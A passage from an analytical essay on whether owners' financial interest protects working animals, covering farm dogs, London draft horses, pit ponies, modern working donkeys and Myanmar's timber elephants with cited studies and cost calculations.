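So replacement cost can explain the answers even if farmers judge their dogs correctly, though it may not be the whole explanation. The survey asked about the owner's best dog, while the table gives the cost of an ordinary one, and about 10% of the dogs that came from someone else cost more than AU$1,000. The training figure is also low, because it includes pay for only one hour of the owner's time a month. Replacing an outstanding dog might cost several thousand dollars, and AU$2,000 would then be on the low side even for an owner who is indifferent to the dog.

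Arnott and colleagues propose telling owners what a dog's work is worth, then asking them again. Owners who had underestimated their dogs should then offer more, but those thinking about the price of a replacement would have little reason to change their answer. At the high end, 12% of owners said they would pay more than AU$5,000, which is above even the higher total. Some of them may own dogs they couldn't match at any ordinary price, and others may just be fond of the dog.

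A year of training protects a herding dog less than one might expect. It makes an ordinary vet's bill worth paying, which is far more than anyone spends on a laying hen. But puppies are cheap, so the most an owner will spend on the dog stays low, however valuable its work.

### Farm dogs in New Zealand

Owners' answers give little evidence of how a dog feels from day to day. In *TeamMate*, Isaksen, Linney and colleagues had vets examine 641 working farm dogs belonging to 126 owners on New Zealand's South Island. All the dogs were at least 18 months old and in full work, so the sample left out many dogs that had already failed at the work.

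The vets found something abnormal in 74% of the dogs, but they counted even healed scars and worn teeth. The most common problems were in the skin and in the joints, bones or muscles, each affecting about 42% of the dogs. When the dogs trotted, 12% or 13% were lame. The vets also scored 30% as underweight, but that figure is doubtful because the scoring system was designed to judge fat in overweight dogs, and nobody has established the ideal weight for a lean, athletic dog.

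The housing is easier to interpret. About half the dogs had no bedding in their kennels. Of the dogs for which the researchers had kennel details, 81% slept in uninsulated kennels, in a region where winter temperatures drop well below freezing. About one dog in six had calluses, probably from lying on hard surfaces. Some dogs had rejected the bedding their owners gave them, and some owners provided it only in winter. Still, Isaksen and colleagues cite evidence that low temperatures are linked to higher stress hormones in dogs and that dogs in heated kennels rest more.

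A later paper from the same project, Isaksen, Linney and colleagues (2021), also titled *TeamMate*, followed 589 of the dogs for up to four years to see which ones stopped working. The farms lost 81 dogs, of which 59 died or were put down and 22 retired. Of the 81, 31 (38%) were at least ten years old when a vet last examined them. This doesn't mean that 38% of all farm dogs work to the age of ten. Only 6% of the 589 were that old when they joined the study. The older dogs accounted for 16 of the 22 retirements but only a quarter of the deaths.

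Lameness multiplied the odds that a dog would die or leave work before the next visit by 1.8 according to the paper's abstract and 2.0 according to its results table. A lame dog works less well and the farmer eventually loses it, so the farmer's interest seems coupled to the dog's welfare, but only loosely. Vets recorded lameness at 178 examinations, and after 156 of these (88%) the dog had neither died nor retired by the next visit. Some of these dogs no doubt recovered and some may have worked less for a while, but others probably went on working in pain.

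Bedding seems to matter even less to the farmer. The researchers found no clear difference in the risk of loss between dogs with and without bedding. Body condition didn't predict which dogs would drop out either. If this is right, a farmer who leaves a dog on bare boards in July won't lose it any sooner, and may never notice a difference in its work. An indifferent farmer would then have no reason to provide a warm bed, although one is cheap enough that a farmer who cared a little would.

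A herding dog spends little of its life herding. The Australian estimate of 200 hours of peak work a year is about 2% of the year. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the dog spends most of its time in a kennel, in a run, on a chain or following the farmer about. Its skill gives the farmer a reason to keep it reasonably sound and not to frighten it at work, but what it does for the rest of the day depends on him.

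Many of these dogs probably have lives worth living. They get far more exercise than most pets, do work they are strongly motivated to do, and many remain active into old age. A life worth living is less likely for a dog that is lame, cold and chained up between musters, and the farmer's interest in the dog's work does little to prevent those conditions from occurring together.

Age also matters: the odds of loss for dogs between three and five years old were about a third of those for dogs under three. An earlier New Zealand survey that Isaksen and colleagues cite found that partly trained dogs were more likely to die than fully trained ones. Replacement cost could explain this, because a farmer loses less when a half-trained dog dies. But young dogs are also more excitable and less experienced, so they may get hurt more often.

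Training can't always give a dog the skill, either. In another Australian study that Isaksen and colleagues cite, 89% of dismissed dogs had problems of temperament or training, and more than half were said to lack natural working ability. Farmers can't force a dog to herd, so they have reason to treat a talented dog well but little reason to keep an untalented one. Isaksen and colleagues think owners probably put down some of these dogs, because energetic dogs that need constant stimulation are hard to place in a home.

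### Police and guide dogs

Police forces and guide dog schools invest more in each dog than a farmer does, which gives them a stronger financial reason to keep it working. Their vets also follow the dogs more closely. Isaksen and colleagues report that guide dogs in the United Kingdom work for an average of 8.5 years, until they are ten or eleven. But the median New Zealand police dog stops working at age 6.6, and only 40% are still working at the standard retirement age of eight. Worn joints and bad backs end many police dogs' careers.

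This doesn't show that police dogs have worse lives than farm dogs. A police dog that slows down may put its handler in danger, so the force has a strong reason to retire it. A farmer can keep using a slow dog and give the hardest work to a younger one. Isaksen and colleagues point out that a farm dog may therefore keep working after illness or injury has lowered its performance, which may prevent it from recovering. A long working life can therefore mean either that a dog stayed healthy or that nobody had a reason to retire it.

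The failure rate is also higher. Cobb and colleagues say that many organisations that train working dogs graduate only about half the dogs they breed or recruit. A farmer who succeeds with four dogs in five needs 1.25 recruits for each working dog, while an organisation that succeeds with half needs two. Each graduate is therefore more expensive to replace and so better protected, but the organisation also produces one surplus dog for every dog it puts to work.

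Guide dogs may still be the best case among working dogs, because they do so much of their work in ordinary human company. A farmer can leave his dog in a kennel until the next muster, but a blind person needs the dog nearby whenever they go out, and it usually lives in the house. Close company isn't always good for the dog, though. Cobb and colleagues describe early service dogs that families kept tethered to an autistic child for unrealistic lengths of time. The dogs suffered undue stress, and the families seem to have been unaware of it rather than indifferent.

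### Turnspit and cart dogs

If skill protects a dog, dogs doing unskilled work should fare worse. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, British cooks used small dogs to turn roasting meat. The dog walked inside a wheel mounted on the kitchen wall, and a chain or rope connected the wheel to the spit. In many European towns, bakers, butchers and hawkers used dogs to pull small carts.

Fenoaltea's model predicts little protection for these dogs, because walking in a wheel takes effort but hardly any care, and the wheel keeps the dog in the right place. Dari-Mattiacci's account predicts no more, since a cook can see at once when the spit stops and so will rarely punish a dog that is working. The dogs were presumably also cheap to replace, since any small, sturdy dog could learn to walk in a wheel, and a hawker could put another stray in the harness.

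In a much-repeated story, cooks threw a hot coal into the wheel to make a slow turnspit dog run. It is hard to know how often anyone did this. The method would make sense for a cook who didn't care about the dog, but a shepherd who tried something similar on a heading dog would probably end up with scattered sheep and a dog that wouldn't come back to him.

The contrast is suggestive, but the evidence for it is poor. No vet examined a sample of turnspit dogs, and much of what people wrote about cart dogs came from campaigners who wanted to ban the carts. Cart owners were often poor, and a poor shepherd may have fed his dog badly too. Some cart dogs were strong, well-trained animals whose owners depended on them for a living. Those owners had some reason to keep their dogs fed and rested, as a carter did with his horse, because an exhausted or footsore dog can't pull a full load for long.

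The owner had little reason to go easy on the dog during work, as long as it could still pull the next day. In Britain, Parliament set the limit by banning dog carts in London in 1839 and in the rest of the country in 1854.

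## Draft horses: valuable property that wears out

Between 1884 and 1894 the Stag Brewery in London paid an average of £84 for a dray horse, about forty weeks' wages for one of its second-class draymen. Although an animal that expensive would seem worth looking after, Morris (2007) argues in *From Horse Power to Horsepower* that feed and stabling cost so much in nineteenth-century cities that it paid to work a few horses to death rather than keep more of them and work them less.

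Many owners thought about their horses in much the same way. Hoel's *Review of The Horse in the City* (2009) describes a history by Clay McShane and Joel Tarr in which the urban horse is a "living machine" that people ran for profit. The owner of a machine wants to know its purchase price, running costs, working life and final sale price. A horse's owner could use the same figures to work out when sparing the animal made financial sense.

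### The arithmetic of wear

Suppose a firm needs a fixed amount of hauling done. A horse costs *K* a year to keep, does *w* units of work a year and lasts *L* years. *D* is the difference between its purchase price and what it fetches at the end. Over its career the horse costs *D* + *KL* and does *wL* units of work, so each unit costs

*K*/*w* + *D*/(*wL*).

The term *K*/*w* is the cost of keeping the horse per unit of work. It falls as the horse works harder, because a horse eats and takes up a stall whether it works or not. The term *D*/(*wL*) is the value the horse loses, divided by all the work it will do.

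If every horse had a fixed number of miles in it, its lifetime work, *wL*, would be the same at any pace, and the owner would always save money by using up the miles faster, however expensive the horse. Sparing the horse saves money only if overwork reduces its lifetime work by enough to outweigh the saving on keep. That is most likely when horses are expensive and feed and stabling are cheap. A rise in the price of oats or city land therefore gives the owner a reason to drive the horse harder, even if he goes on feeding it well.

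Dykes printed the Stag Brewery's accounts in *The London Work Horse in Street and Stable* in the 1890s. The brewery's average horse served six years and eight months. Keep, including bedding, cost 18s. 5d. a week in 1893 (there were twenty shillings to the pound), shoeing cost £3 10s. a year, and the vet cost 8s. 11d. a year, for a total of about £52 a year. The journalist W. J. Gordon reported that brewers often got over £20 for a horse they had finished with. If resold for £20, the average horse lost £64 in value, or £9.60 a year, less than a fifth of its yearly upkeep.

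Suppose the brewery could get a quarter more work a year out of each horse. The right-hand column gives invented figures for this case, in which the horse also eats more and ends up worth only its carcass.

| | Usual pace | A quarter more work a year |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | £84 | £84 |
| Value at the end | £20 | £4 |
| Keep, shoeing and vet, per year | £52 | £57 |
| Years in work | 6⅔ | 4 |
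| Loss of value, per year | £9.60 | £20 |
| Total cost per year | £61.60 | £77 |
| Cost of one usual year's work | £61.60 | £61.60 |

The brewery breaks even if the overworked horse lasts four years and gains if it lasts longer, even though in four years the horse does only five ordinary years' work instead of six and two-thirds. The brewery also worked new horses only three half-days a week for their first three months, which wasted about £10 of keep on each one. Including that £10 raises the break-even point to only about 4.1 years.

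Morris's argument therefore works even for some of the most expensive working horses in London. Whether it describes what owners did depends on how much faster harder work wore out a horse, which varied greatly between jobs.

### Drays, omnibuses and cabs

Gordon surveyed London's working horses in 1893. *The Brewer's Horse* reports that brewery horses were often out for fourteen hours a day and sometimes sixteen, with Sundays off and a light load on Mondays. *The Cab Horse*, also by Gordon, covers cab horses, and *The Horse World of London*, in the *Manawatu Herald*, gives extracts from his survey on omnibus horses. The figures for delivery vans come from *Horse v. Motor* (1912) in *Commercial Motor*, a trade paper for motor vehicles that had some interest in making horses look expensive.

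| Horse | Usual work | Price | Years in that work | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery dray | 14 hours a day, at a walk | £84–90 | 6–7½ | £20–32 |
| Omnibus | 12 miles a day at 5 mph | – | 5 | – |
| Delivery van | Up to 25 miles a day, 45–50 hours a week | £50 | 6–7 | – |
| Cab | Over 200 miles a week in season | £30 | 3 | £9 |

Working hours were a poor guide to how quickly a horse wore out. The omnibus horse covered its twelve miles at five miles an hour, which took less than two and a half hours, yet it wore out sooner than a dray horse that was out all day. The dray moved at a walk and stood still while the men unloaded it, whereas the omnibus kept stopping and starting. Because "it is the pace that kills", as Gordon writes in *The Carriage Horse*, carriage horses could manage only about fourteen miles a day, five days a week, even with a light load.

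Extra miles probably took a lot of work off an omnibus horse's lifetime total, so the owner had a reason to stop early. *The Scenery of London* describes eleven horses to each omnibus. Each horse made one journey out and back a day and had a regular day off. If a horse seemed tired, the driver could have it put on the last journey so that it rested longer. Morris also gives eleven horses per vehicle as typical, which does not fit well with his claim that owners preferred to wear out a small number of horses.

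Morris's figure for streetcar horses, a life expectancy of "barely two years", is also hard to reconcile with other accounts. An 1877 article on American tramways, in the Masonic Periodicals archive, gives an average of four years' service for well-chosen horses, up from three or three and a half. For London omnibus horses, an early article on Dickens Journals Online gives three to four years, compared with about five in the 1890s. Morris may have had the worst lines in mind. He also reports that New York carted away nearly 15,000 dead horses in 1880, when New York and Brooklyn together had 150,000 to 175,000 horses. That is roughly one horse in ten, but the count includes every kind of horse and leaves out those that owners sold outside the city before they died.

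Even by the better figures, draft horses were worked hard. A London omnibus horse started work at age five and finished at ten, while Commercial Motor says that a horse can live for fifteen to twenty years. According to the article on Dickens Journals Online, overwork was among the most common disorders in the omnibus company's stables, even though the company had an interest in preserving its horses.

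It also did little for the horse during the other twenty-one hours of the day. One omnibus company kept 700 horses at Fulham, half of them on an upper floor. Morris describes city stables as generally dark, badly ventilated and crowded, because land was expensive. A horse can pull well after a dull night in a narrow stall, so the owner had little to gain from providing a bigger stall unless crowding made the horses ill.

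In 1872 an epidemic of horse influenza killed about 5% of urban horses in the north-eastern United States and left many more too weak to work. For the owner of a horse worth £84, a 5% risk of death meant an expected loss of £4.20, and an epidemic on that scale did not come every year, so preventing deaths alone would hardly have paid for roomier stables. The interruption to work did far more damage, but most of that loss fell on people who didn't own the stables. Goods piled up at the docks, and fire ravaged central Boston because there weren't enough healthy horses to pull the engines.

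### How good was a brewery horse's life?

Brewery horses are the strongest candidates for a counterexample. Gordon found them healthy and remarkably placid. Farriers at the Courage brewery made each shoe to fit the hoof, and many brewery horses wore a different kind on each foot. Dykes says that horses at the Stag Brewery that had to stand in the cold after a hard pull were prone to chills, which might show as a fever at night. The stable watched them closely and called the superintendent out at once if a horse's temperature rose sharply.

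Gordon and Dykes both admired these horses, and Dykes got his information from the superintendent, so their accounts may be biased. The resale prices are stronger evidence. Courage sold horses it considered past brewery work for an average of £32, which no buyer would have paid for a broken-down horse.

The vet's bill of 8s. 11d. a year, less than half the cost of a week's keep, is more ambiguous. The horses may have been very healthy, but the brewery may also have sold sick ones instead of treating them. A team moves at the pace of its slowest horse, and Gordon says brewers rejected a weak one as soon as they noticed it.

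Good horses were also hard to find. One London stable manager told Dykes that if he advertised for twenty heavy geldings, he would be lucky to get one good pair. The scarcity made good horses more expensive to replace, which helps explain why a brewery would look after a sound horse even if nobody there was fond of it.

Self-interest of that kind may not explain everything, though. Breweries competed for prizes at the annual Cart Horse Parade, and a handsome team presumably advertised the beer. To that extent, keeping the horses in good condition was profitable because the public liked horses, much as the egg producer built cage-free housing to keep McDonald's as a customer. Another brewery, Hoare's, worked its horses only five days a week and had the horse-keeper examine any that had been out for ten hours. It kept them for about six years, no longer than breweries that worked theirs six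 days a week. Hoare's sold its horses at the slightest sign of decline, so they may have had more years left, but these figures don't show that the shorter week paid for itself.

A brewery horse probably had a life worth living while the brewery owned it. It ate well, worked in company and had at least a day's rest a week. It also pulled very heavy loads through long days, and Dykes says its legs began to stiffen when it was about nine years old.

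### Farm horses

Many heavy horses started work on a farm, where grass was cheaper than bought hay and oats. A farmer needed enough horses for the spring ploughing and sowing, so some had little to do in other seasons. A young horse also gained value while it worked. A well-matched pair could fetch £200 in London at age five, and Dykes notes that each extra inch of thickness in the leg below the knee added £10 to the price. A farmer who underfed a colt or worked it too hard stunted its growth and lost money on the sale, so he had a financial reason to keep it healthy.

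A mare with a foal was worse off. According to the handbook that contains Dykes's chapter, horses on large farms worked at least nine or ten hours a day in the busy season. A mare might come in at noon soaked in sweat, with only poor milk for her hungry foal, which often lost its hair and grew badly. The handbook calls this close to cruelty and says that breeding in such conditions can't pay, but also that the practice was common. Perhaps these farmers, like McGuckian with his coughing pigs, were slow to see what they were losing, or perhaps they judged that sowing the crop on time was worth more than the foal.

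### When the driver doesn't own the horse

The formula assumes that whoever decides how hard the horse works also pays for the wear, which was rarely true in the cab trade. A cabman usually hired his horse and cab by the day, for between nine and eighteen shillings depending on the season, and kept the fares. He could earn more by driving the horse farther, and he didn't pay for the damage to its legs. Gordon says that most cabmen treated the horse as a machine, like a hired tricycle, and returned it "in a sufficiently sound state to avoid comment". Masters who drove their own cabs took better care of their property.

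At the bottom of the trade, a horse might haul coal from Monday to Saturday and pull a hired cab on Sunday. Its owner earned money from it all seven days, and the Sunday cabman had no reason to care how tired it would be on Monday.

Waged drivers also became more common in Montreal. Olson, in *The Urban Horse and the Shaping of Montreal, 1840–1914*, counts household heads in the carting trades. In 1861, 34 of 750 (5%) were drivers working for wages. By 1901, 874 of 2,303 (38%) were. These men drove horses that belonged to livery stables, haulage firms and the street railway.

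This wasn't necessarily worse for the horses, because big firms could keep spares. Commercial Motor calculated that a firm with seven horses on the road six days a week needed an eighth so that each could have a weekday off. A man with one horse would need a second to do the same. Gordon noticed that larger cab yards always gave a horse one day off in seven, but where the owner had only a cab or two and perhaps two or three horses, "the horses have a hard time of it".

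### The second-hand horse

When breweries, omnibus companies and cab-masters had finished with a horse, they usually sold it for lighter or rougher work. Number One London's *The Sale Yard*, another extract from Gordon, mentions a trade in "second-hand, and many-another-hand" horses from the city's stables.

The horse had less protection after each sale. Suppose a tradesman pays £9 for a cab horse that originally cost £30. Gordon says that a cab horse's carcass was worth as many shillings as the horse had cost in pounds, so this one would fetch 30 shillings. The most the tradesman can lose by working it to death is therefore £7 10s, which would cover less than two months' keep at the Stag Brewery's rate of about £1 a week. His own horse surely cost less to feed, but he still has far more to gain by getting another hour's work out of it each day than by making it last another year.

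Second-hand work could go on for years. A cab horse finished cab work at about seven years old. Gordon, in *The Horse-World of Victorian London*, visited a firm that slaughtered 26,000 London horses a year, where the men put the horses' average age at just over eleven. That average includes injured and unwanted young horses as well as old ones, so it doesn't show how long any particular horse spent in second-hand work. The firm also killed favourite horses whose masters had died, to keep them out of cruel hands, so some people clearly feared what a sale might lead to.

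A horse's value could even prolong its suffering. If it fell in the street and couldn't get up, the driver had no right to have it killed. The horse lay there while somebody found the owner, who often sent for a vet in the hope of saving his property. Once the owner gave permission, the slaughterers arrived and killed it within half an hour.

A brewery horse's record looks good partly because it ends when the brewery sells the horse. Nobody published careful accounts of how a twelve-year-old dray horse fared after a poor carter bought it.

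### Pit ponies

Ponies pulled tubs of coal along the underground roads of many British mines, and accounts of how well they lived conflict. People who say collieries prized their ponies point out that the animals had regular feed, warm underground stables and a horse-keeper. A pony that knew its way in the dark also took time to replace. The Victorian Web, however, presents them as the most pitiable working horses. It says that mine owners saw them as expendable, the lads who drove them often treated them badly, and few survived long.

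The Victorian Web also repeats a claim that 200,000 ponies worked underground in 1876. This is hard to believe, since the usual figure for 1913, when the practice peaked, is about 70,000. The inflated number is a reason to be careful with the site's description of how the ponies were treated, though that description may still be right.

Both accounts could be true of the same pony, because the colliery paid for it while the driver was often paid by the amount of coal he moved. The driver was in much the same position as a cabman with a hired horse, except that a cabman worked in view of the public and the police. Parliament first gave underground horses some protection in the Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 set a minimum age of four and required one horse-keeper for every fifteen horses. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals first raised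 the ponies' treatment with the government in 1876 but gained the right to inspect their conditions only in the twentieth century. Death and injury rates from before 1887 would be better evidence of what collieries did voluntarily than either side's descriptions.

Even a prized pit pony might spend most of its life in the dark. It could pull tubs without ever seeing a field, so the colliery didn't need to bring it to the surface to maintain output.

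### Working horses and donkeys today

Motor vehicles have replaced most of these horses in rich countries, but many people elsewhere still depend on a working horse or donkey for their living. Watson and Clancy report in *Shared work?* (2025) that there are about 54 million donkeys in the world and that nobody knows how many of them work. Large surveys of working horses and donkeys, such as Pritchard and colleagues' in 2005, found widespread lameness, wounds and thinness.

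Chile is an exception. The veterinary scientists Tamara Tadich and Daniela Luna and their colleagues assessed 100 urban draft horses and their owners in the Santiago and Araucanía regions. *Study*, The Horse's news report on the research, says that even the poorest people's horses often lead good and healthy lives. Tadich thinks they do better than working horses in other countries because the work is less intense, the climate is milder, and most owners treat the horse almost like family.

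The study can't separate these causes, since all 100 horses had the advantages of working in Chile. It does suggest that having a poor owner doesn't necessarily mean a horse will fare badly, because the researchers found that welfare varies considerably between countries whose owners have a similar social and economic status. But a poor owner in Santiago may still have more money and a closer vet than a poor owner in rural India. A better test would compare horses doing different work for equally poor owners in the same city. If the horses on light work were clearly sounder, climate and national wealth couldn't explain the difference.

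Work intensity seems the most important of the three, judging by the London horses. Cab, omnibus and dray horses worked in the same climate, but their careers ranged from three years to seven and a half. They also differed in breed and price, so work intensity may not explain the whole difference.

Watson and Clancy, who work for the British charity The Donkey Sanctuary, describe the other extreme. They define "hard work" as relentless physical demands on an animal whose handler may have little choice either. Their example is an Indian brick kiln they observed in 2018, where the heat was already stifling early in the morning. People loaded unfired bricks into panniers on the donkeys' backs, and barefoot men, women and children drove the animals to the kiln. They sometimes hit slow donkeys with a stick, though often this seemed to be habit. But in "decent work", the owner may be able to choose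 how long and how hard the animal works each day.

Great heat makes hard work more dangerous, because an animal pulling or carrying a load then needs more water and rest. Donkeys can be at further risk because, as Watson and Clancy note, they often hide signs of pain and tiredness, so even a handler who means to stop in time may overwork one.

### Why a poor owner may not spare a horse he needs

A brewery with 162 horses could lose one and still deliver nearly all its beer, while a carter who lost his only horse would lose his living. He should therefore be willing to spend a lot to keep it healthy, but he can spend only what he has or can borrow.

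Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse has an open sore under its harness and earns its owner $6 a day. If it rests for ten days, the sore will heal, and the horse will then earn an extra $10 a month for the next year. Resting the horse costs $60 in lost earnings and brings in $120, so an owner with savings would do it even if he cared only about the money. An owner without savings has to borrow the $60 to feed his family and the horse. If the lender charges 15% a month and the owner pays back the whole extra $10 every month, he will still owe about $31 at the end of the year. He is better off financially if he keeps the horse working, even though the sore gets worse.

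This horse is still short of point B on McInerney's curve, so better care would improve both its welfare and its output. Its owner can't afford that care or wait for the return, so the tight coupling between the horse's welfare and the owner's income doesn't help the horse.

Poor owners may come to keep a larger share of working animals. Paul Starkey and Bertha Mudamburi, in Freilichtlabor Lauresham's *Draft Animals in the Past, Present and Future*, say that people tend to give up draft animals once they can afford a motorised alternative. Some owners keep theirs for environmental or other reasons, but where the choice depends on cost, the people still using a horse will often be those least able to pay for its care.

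A Michigan State University horse specialist who has worked with cart-horse owners in Brazil says in *Improving Animal Welfare*, a handbook edited by Temple Grandin, that most owners are not intentionally cruel. Some can't afford to do more, but many don't know what would help. They pack wounds with mud, manure or diesel fuel, which leads to infection, or pad the harness with woven plastic bags, the worst material for the purpose. Clean cotton canvas or an old wool blanket would rub less and let the animal work better, so even an indifferent owner would use one if he knew.

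The handbook also advises owners to let the animal graze whenever it isn't working. This costs nothing where there is grass. At the kiln that Watson and Clancy visited, the brickmakers had stripped off the topsoil to get at the clay, leaving the ground bare.

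## Timber elephants: long lives and slow replacement

The Myanma Timber Enterprise, a state company in Myanmar, owns about 3,000 Asian elephants, which drag felled logs by day and forage for their own food in the forest at night. An elephant takes almost two decades to raise, so its owner should have a much stronger reason to look after it than a farmer has to look after a dog. The enterprise also keeps a logbook on each elephant, and researchers have used these records to follow thousands of elephants from birth or capture until death.

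### The working year

*Causes and Correlates of Calf Mortality in Captive Asian Elephants* (Mar, Lahdenperä and Lummaa, 2012) gives the rules for 2010. An elephant aged 17 to 55 worked three to five days a week, for five or six hours a day with a break at noon, and could drag at most 400 tons of logs a year. Work stopped from mid-February to around mid-June, so the elephants rested through the hottest months. They therefore worked between about 500 and 1,050 hours a year. A London dray horse, out for fourteen hours a day, passed the higher figure in about three months. *Birth seasonality and calf mortality in a large population of Asian elephants* reports that the camps follow these limits strictly, though part of the evidence comes from the enterprise's own logbooks.

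A female elephant stops work about 11 months into a pregnancy of nearly two years and rests until her calf is one. She then does light work with the calf beside her. When it is four or five, the handlers, called mahouts, separate it from her and tame it. It carries baggage until it is 17, then hauls logs until it retires at 55. *Seasonal variation of health in Asian elephants* (Franco dos Santos, Berger and colleagues, 2020) reports that retired elephants live in nursing camps until they die. Vets check every elephant twice a month, but during the study they could usually offer only limited treatment.

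At night the elephants choose their own company and mates. They wear hobbles, which restrict how they walk, and *Investigating associations between nematode infection and three measures of sociality* reports that they usually stay near the camp.

### What slow replacement is worth

An elephant begins full work about 19 years after conception. A mother rests from work for nearly two years for each calf, and a quarter of calves die before they are five, so the enterprise loses about two and a half years of a female's work for every calf that reaches five. A manager who loses a 20-year-old elephant also loses up to 35 years of future work.

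An elephant's long working life gives its keeper less reason to spare it than one might expect. Suppose the keeper cannot replace the elephant. At the usual pace, it works for 38 years. If he gets a quarter more work out of it each year, it lasts 25 years (an invented figure). The table shows what each choice is worth to him at the start, in years of work at the usual pace.

| Interest rate | Usual pace for 38 years | A quarter more work for 25 years |
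|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 31.3 |
| 3% | 22.5 | 21.8 |
| 5% | 16.9 | 17.6 |

An overworked elephant does less work over its lifetime, but does more of it early. At 5% interest, a year's work 30 years from now is worth less than a quarter of a year's work today, so the keeper gains by wearing the elephant out. Slow replacement therefore protects an elephant best when its keeper is patient. A state company that expects to be logging in forty years may be patient, but a contractor with a short licence is not, unless he can sell the elephant for a price that reflects the working years it has left.

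The enterprise also didn't have to wait for calves to grow up. Lahdenperä, Mar and colleagues (2018), in *Differences in age-specific mortality between wild-caught and captive-born Asian elephants*, report that the government captured 22 to 283 wild elephants a year between 1970 and 1993, over 2,000 in all. Those caught in stockades, which trap a whole group at once, were 14 years old on average. Until routine capture was banned in the mid-1990s, replacing a working elephant therefore cost at most as much as catching and taming another. None of these studies gives that cost. But most of the evidence that timber elephants live long comes from those years, so slow breeding can't be the whole explanation.

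### Camps and zoos

*Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared elephants in European zoos with protected populations in Africa and Asia, using records of over 4,500 animals. Asian elephants had a median lifespan of 41.7 years in Myanmar's timber camps and 18.9 years in the zoos.

Both medians cover only females born in captivity, so they leave out males, which die younger, and elephants caught in the wild, which made up about half of the timber workforce. They exclude stillbirths and premature births but include calves that died in infancy or around the time of taming. For elephants born in the camps, Lahdenperä and colleagues predict a median of 45 years for females and only 31 for males, even in the best conditions on record. Fewer than half of the calves born alive therefore reach retirement at 55.

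The 95% confidence interval for the zoo median is wide, at 17.7 to 34.0 years, but its upper end is still below the lower end of the camps' interval, 38.2 years. Infant mortality in zoos was more than double that in the camps. A female's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to one year in a zoo, compared with 83% in the camps. A longer manuscript of the paper, *Compromised survivorship, fecundity and population persistence in zoo elephants*, shows that the 42% is based on only 24 zoo calves, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

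The manuscript also shows that the camps' advantage depends on whether an elephant was born in captivity or caught in the wild. Wild-caught adult females survived about as well in zoos as in the camps, unless the researchers excluded the first eight years after capture in Myanmar. The comparison slightly favors the zoos, because their records begin when an elephant arrives and omit any that died on the way.

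Zoos also use elephants, for display, so comparing zoo elephants with camp elephants doesn't show how elephants in use fare against those left alone. Zoo elephants also live in a different climate, move between institutions and often lack the family groups they would have in a forest. Zoo-born calves are heavier at birth than camp calves, and zoo adults are fatter. Clubb and colleagues suggest that stress and obesity explain many of the early deaths. *Elephant Endotheliotropic Herpesvirus Impact in the European Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Population* followed 247 captive-born elephants that had survived their first month, and a herpesvirus caused 33 of the 63 deaths. Any of these differences could shorten a zoo elephant's life, so the longer lives of camp elephants don't show that hauling logs suits them.

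Zoos have also improved. Species360's *ZIMS in Research* describes a newer study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants over six decades. ZSL, the London zoological society that led the study, says that recent survival in zoos is comparable to that of Myanmar's timber elephants, and in some cases higher. Born Free, a campaign group, replies in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?* that the starting point was very low. Even so, the earlier survival gap between zoo and timber elephants has since closed, so it is better evidence about zoos before 2005 than about logging.

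Wild elephants would be a better comparison, but nobody has equally good records for wild Asian ones. Among wild African elephants in Kenya's Amboseli National Park, the median female lifespan was 56.0 years, or 35.9 when Clubb and colleagues included spearings, shootings and other deaths caused by people. The timber females' 41.7 years falls between the two. The comparison is rough because the species differ, but it suggests that timber elephants die younger than well-protected wild elephants and live longer than some wild elephants that people attack.

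Survival is only part of welfare, and stress hormones give some evidence about how the work feels to the elephants. *Stress and body condition are associated with climate and demography* found that hormone levels were raised in only some working months. It suggests that hard work or humid heat caused the peaks and that the elephants were not chronically stressed.

### Catching wild elephants

The effect of capture is easier to isolate, because wild-caught and camp-born elephants work under the same rules, forage in the same forests and see the same vets. Lahdenperä and colleagues compared 2,072 elephants captured between 1951 and 2000 with 3,078 born in the camps. Capture shortened median lifespan by about three years in the most favourable case, a female lassoed at age five, and by more than seven years in worse cases.

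Capture raised the risk of death most in the first year, especially for older animals. Capture at age 20 raised the risk of dying that year by 4.1 percentage points, and capture at 40 raised it by 6.0. The extra risk then halved about every two years and had almost disappeared after a decade. For elephants caught at 20, this adds up to roughly a dozen extra deaths per hundred. Harsher taming probably accounts for some of these deaths, since grown elephants resist more than calves.

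These figures leave out elephants that died during capture. Lahdenperä and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 30.1% of elephants died when caught in stockades, 9.7% when sedated and 4.6% when lassoed. Stockades supplied 1,183 of the 2,072 captured elephants in the records. If those death rates held throughout, the captors took about 2,660 elephants from the wild, and nearly 600 of them died before they could be recorded.

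A life worth living is also a low standard for a wild-caught elephant. A calf born in the camps might never have existed without the logging industry, but a captured elephant already had a life in the forest. Its life after capture may have been worth living but much worse than if people had left it alone.

### Taming the calves

Calves born in the camps go through something similar, though usually less harsh. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues describe the procedure in *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* (2020). A team of about eight mahouts restrains the calf with ropes and a breast band for around the first week. Several times a day they surround it, rub it and sing to it. They reward good behaviour and punish aggression. The most intense period lasts four to six weeks, with a vet in the camp throughout.

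Among timber elephant calves in Myanmar, the death rate rose by 55% for males and 66% for females between the ages of three and four. Most of the deaths came in the months just after the taming season. Wild elephants in Amboseli wean their calves at about the same age and show no such peak. Taming is the likely cause, though the calves are also separated from their mothers then. Of the 1,947 calves in the main analysis, 171 died between the ages of four and five and a half.

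In the sample that Mar and colleagues studied, 14 of 749 calves died in their fourth year of life and 49 of 714 in their fifth. At the fourth-year rate, only about 13 would have died in the fifth year, about 36 fewer than actually did. Only nine deaths were recorded in the logbooks as due to taming injuries. Stress may have killed other calves by making them more vulnerable to disease, and some may have coped badly with losing their mothers.

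Crawley, Nandar and colleagues (2024) measured the stress directly in *Asian elephant calf physiology and mahout perspectives during taming in Myanmar*, taking repeated samples from 41 calves. Stress hormones in the dung rose by about half in the first few days. An enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle rose nearly sevenfold, probably because the calves struggled against the ropes. Most measures settled within ten days, but one based on white blood cells took a month or two. This suggests a short period of severe stress and a slower recovery, which together take up a small part of a forty-year life if the calf survives.

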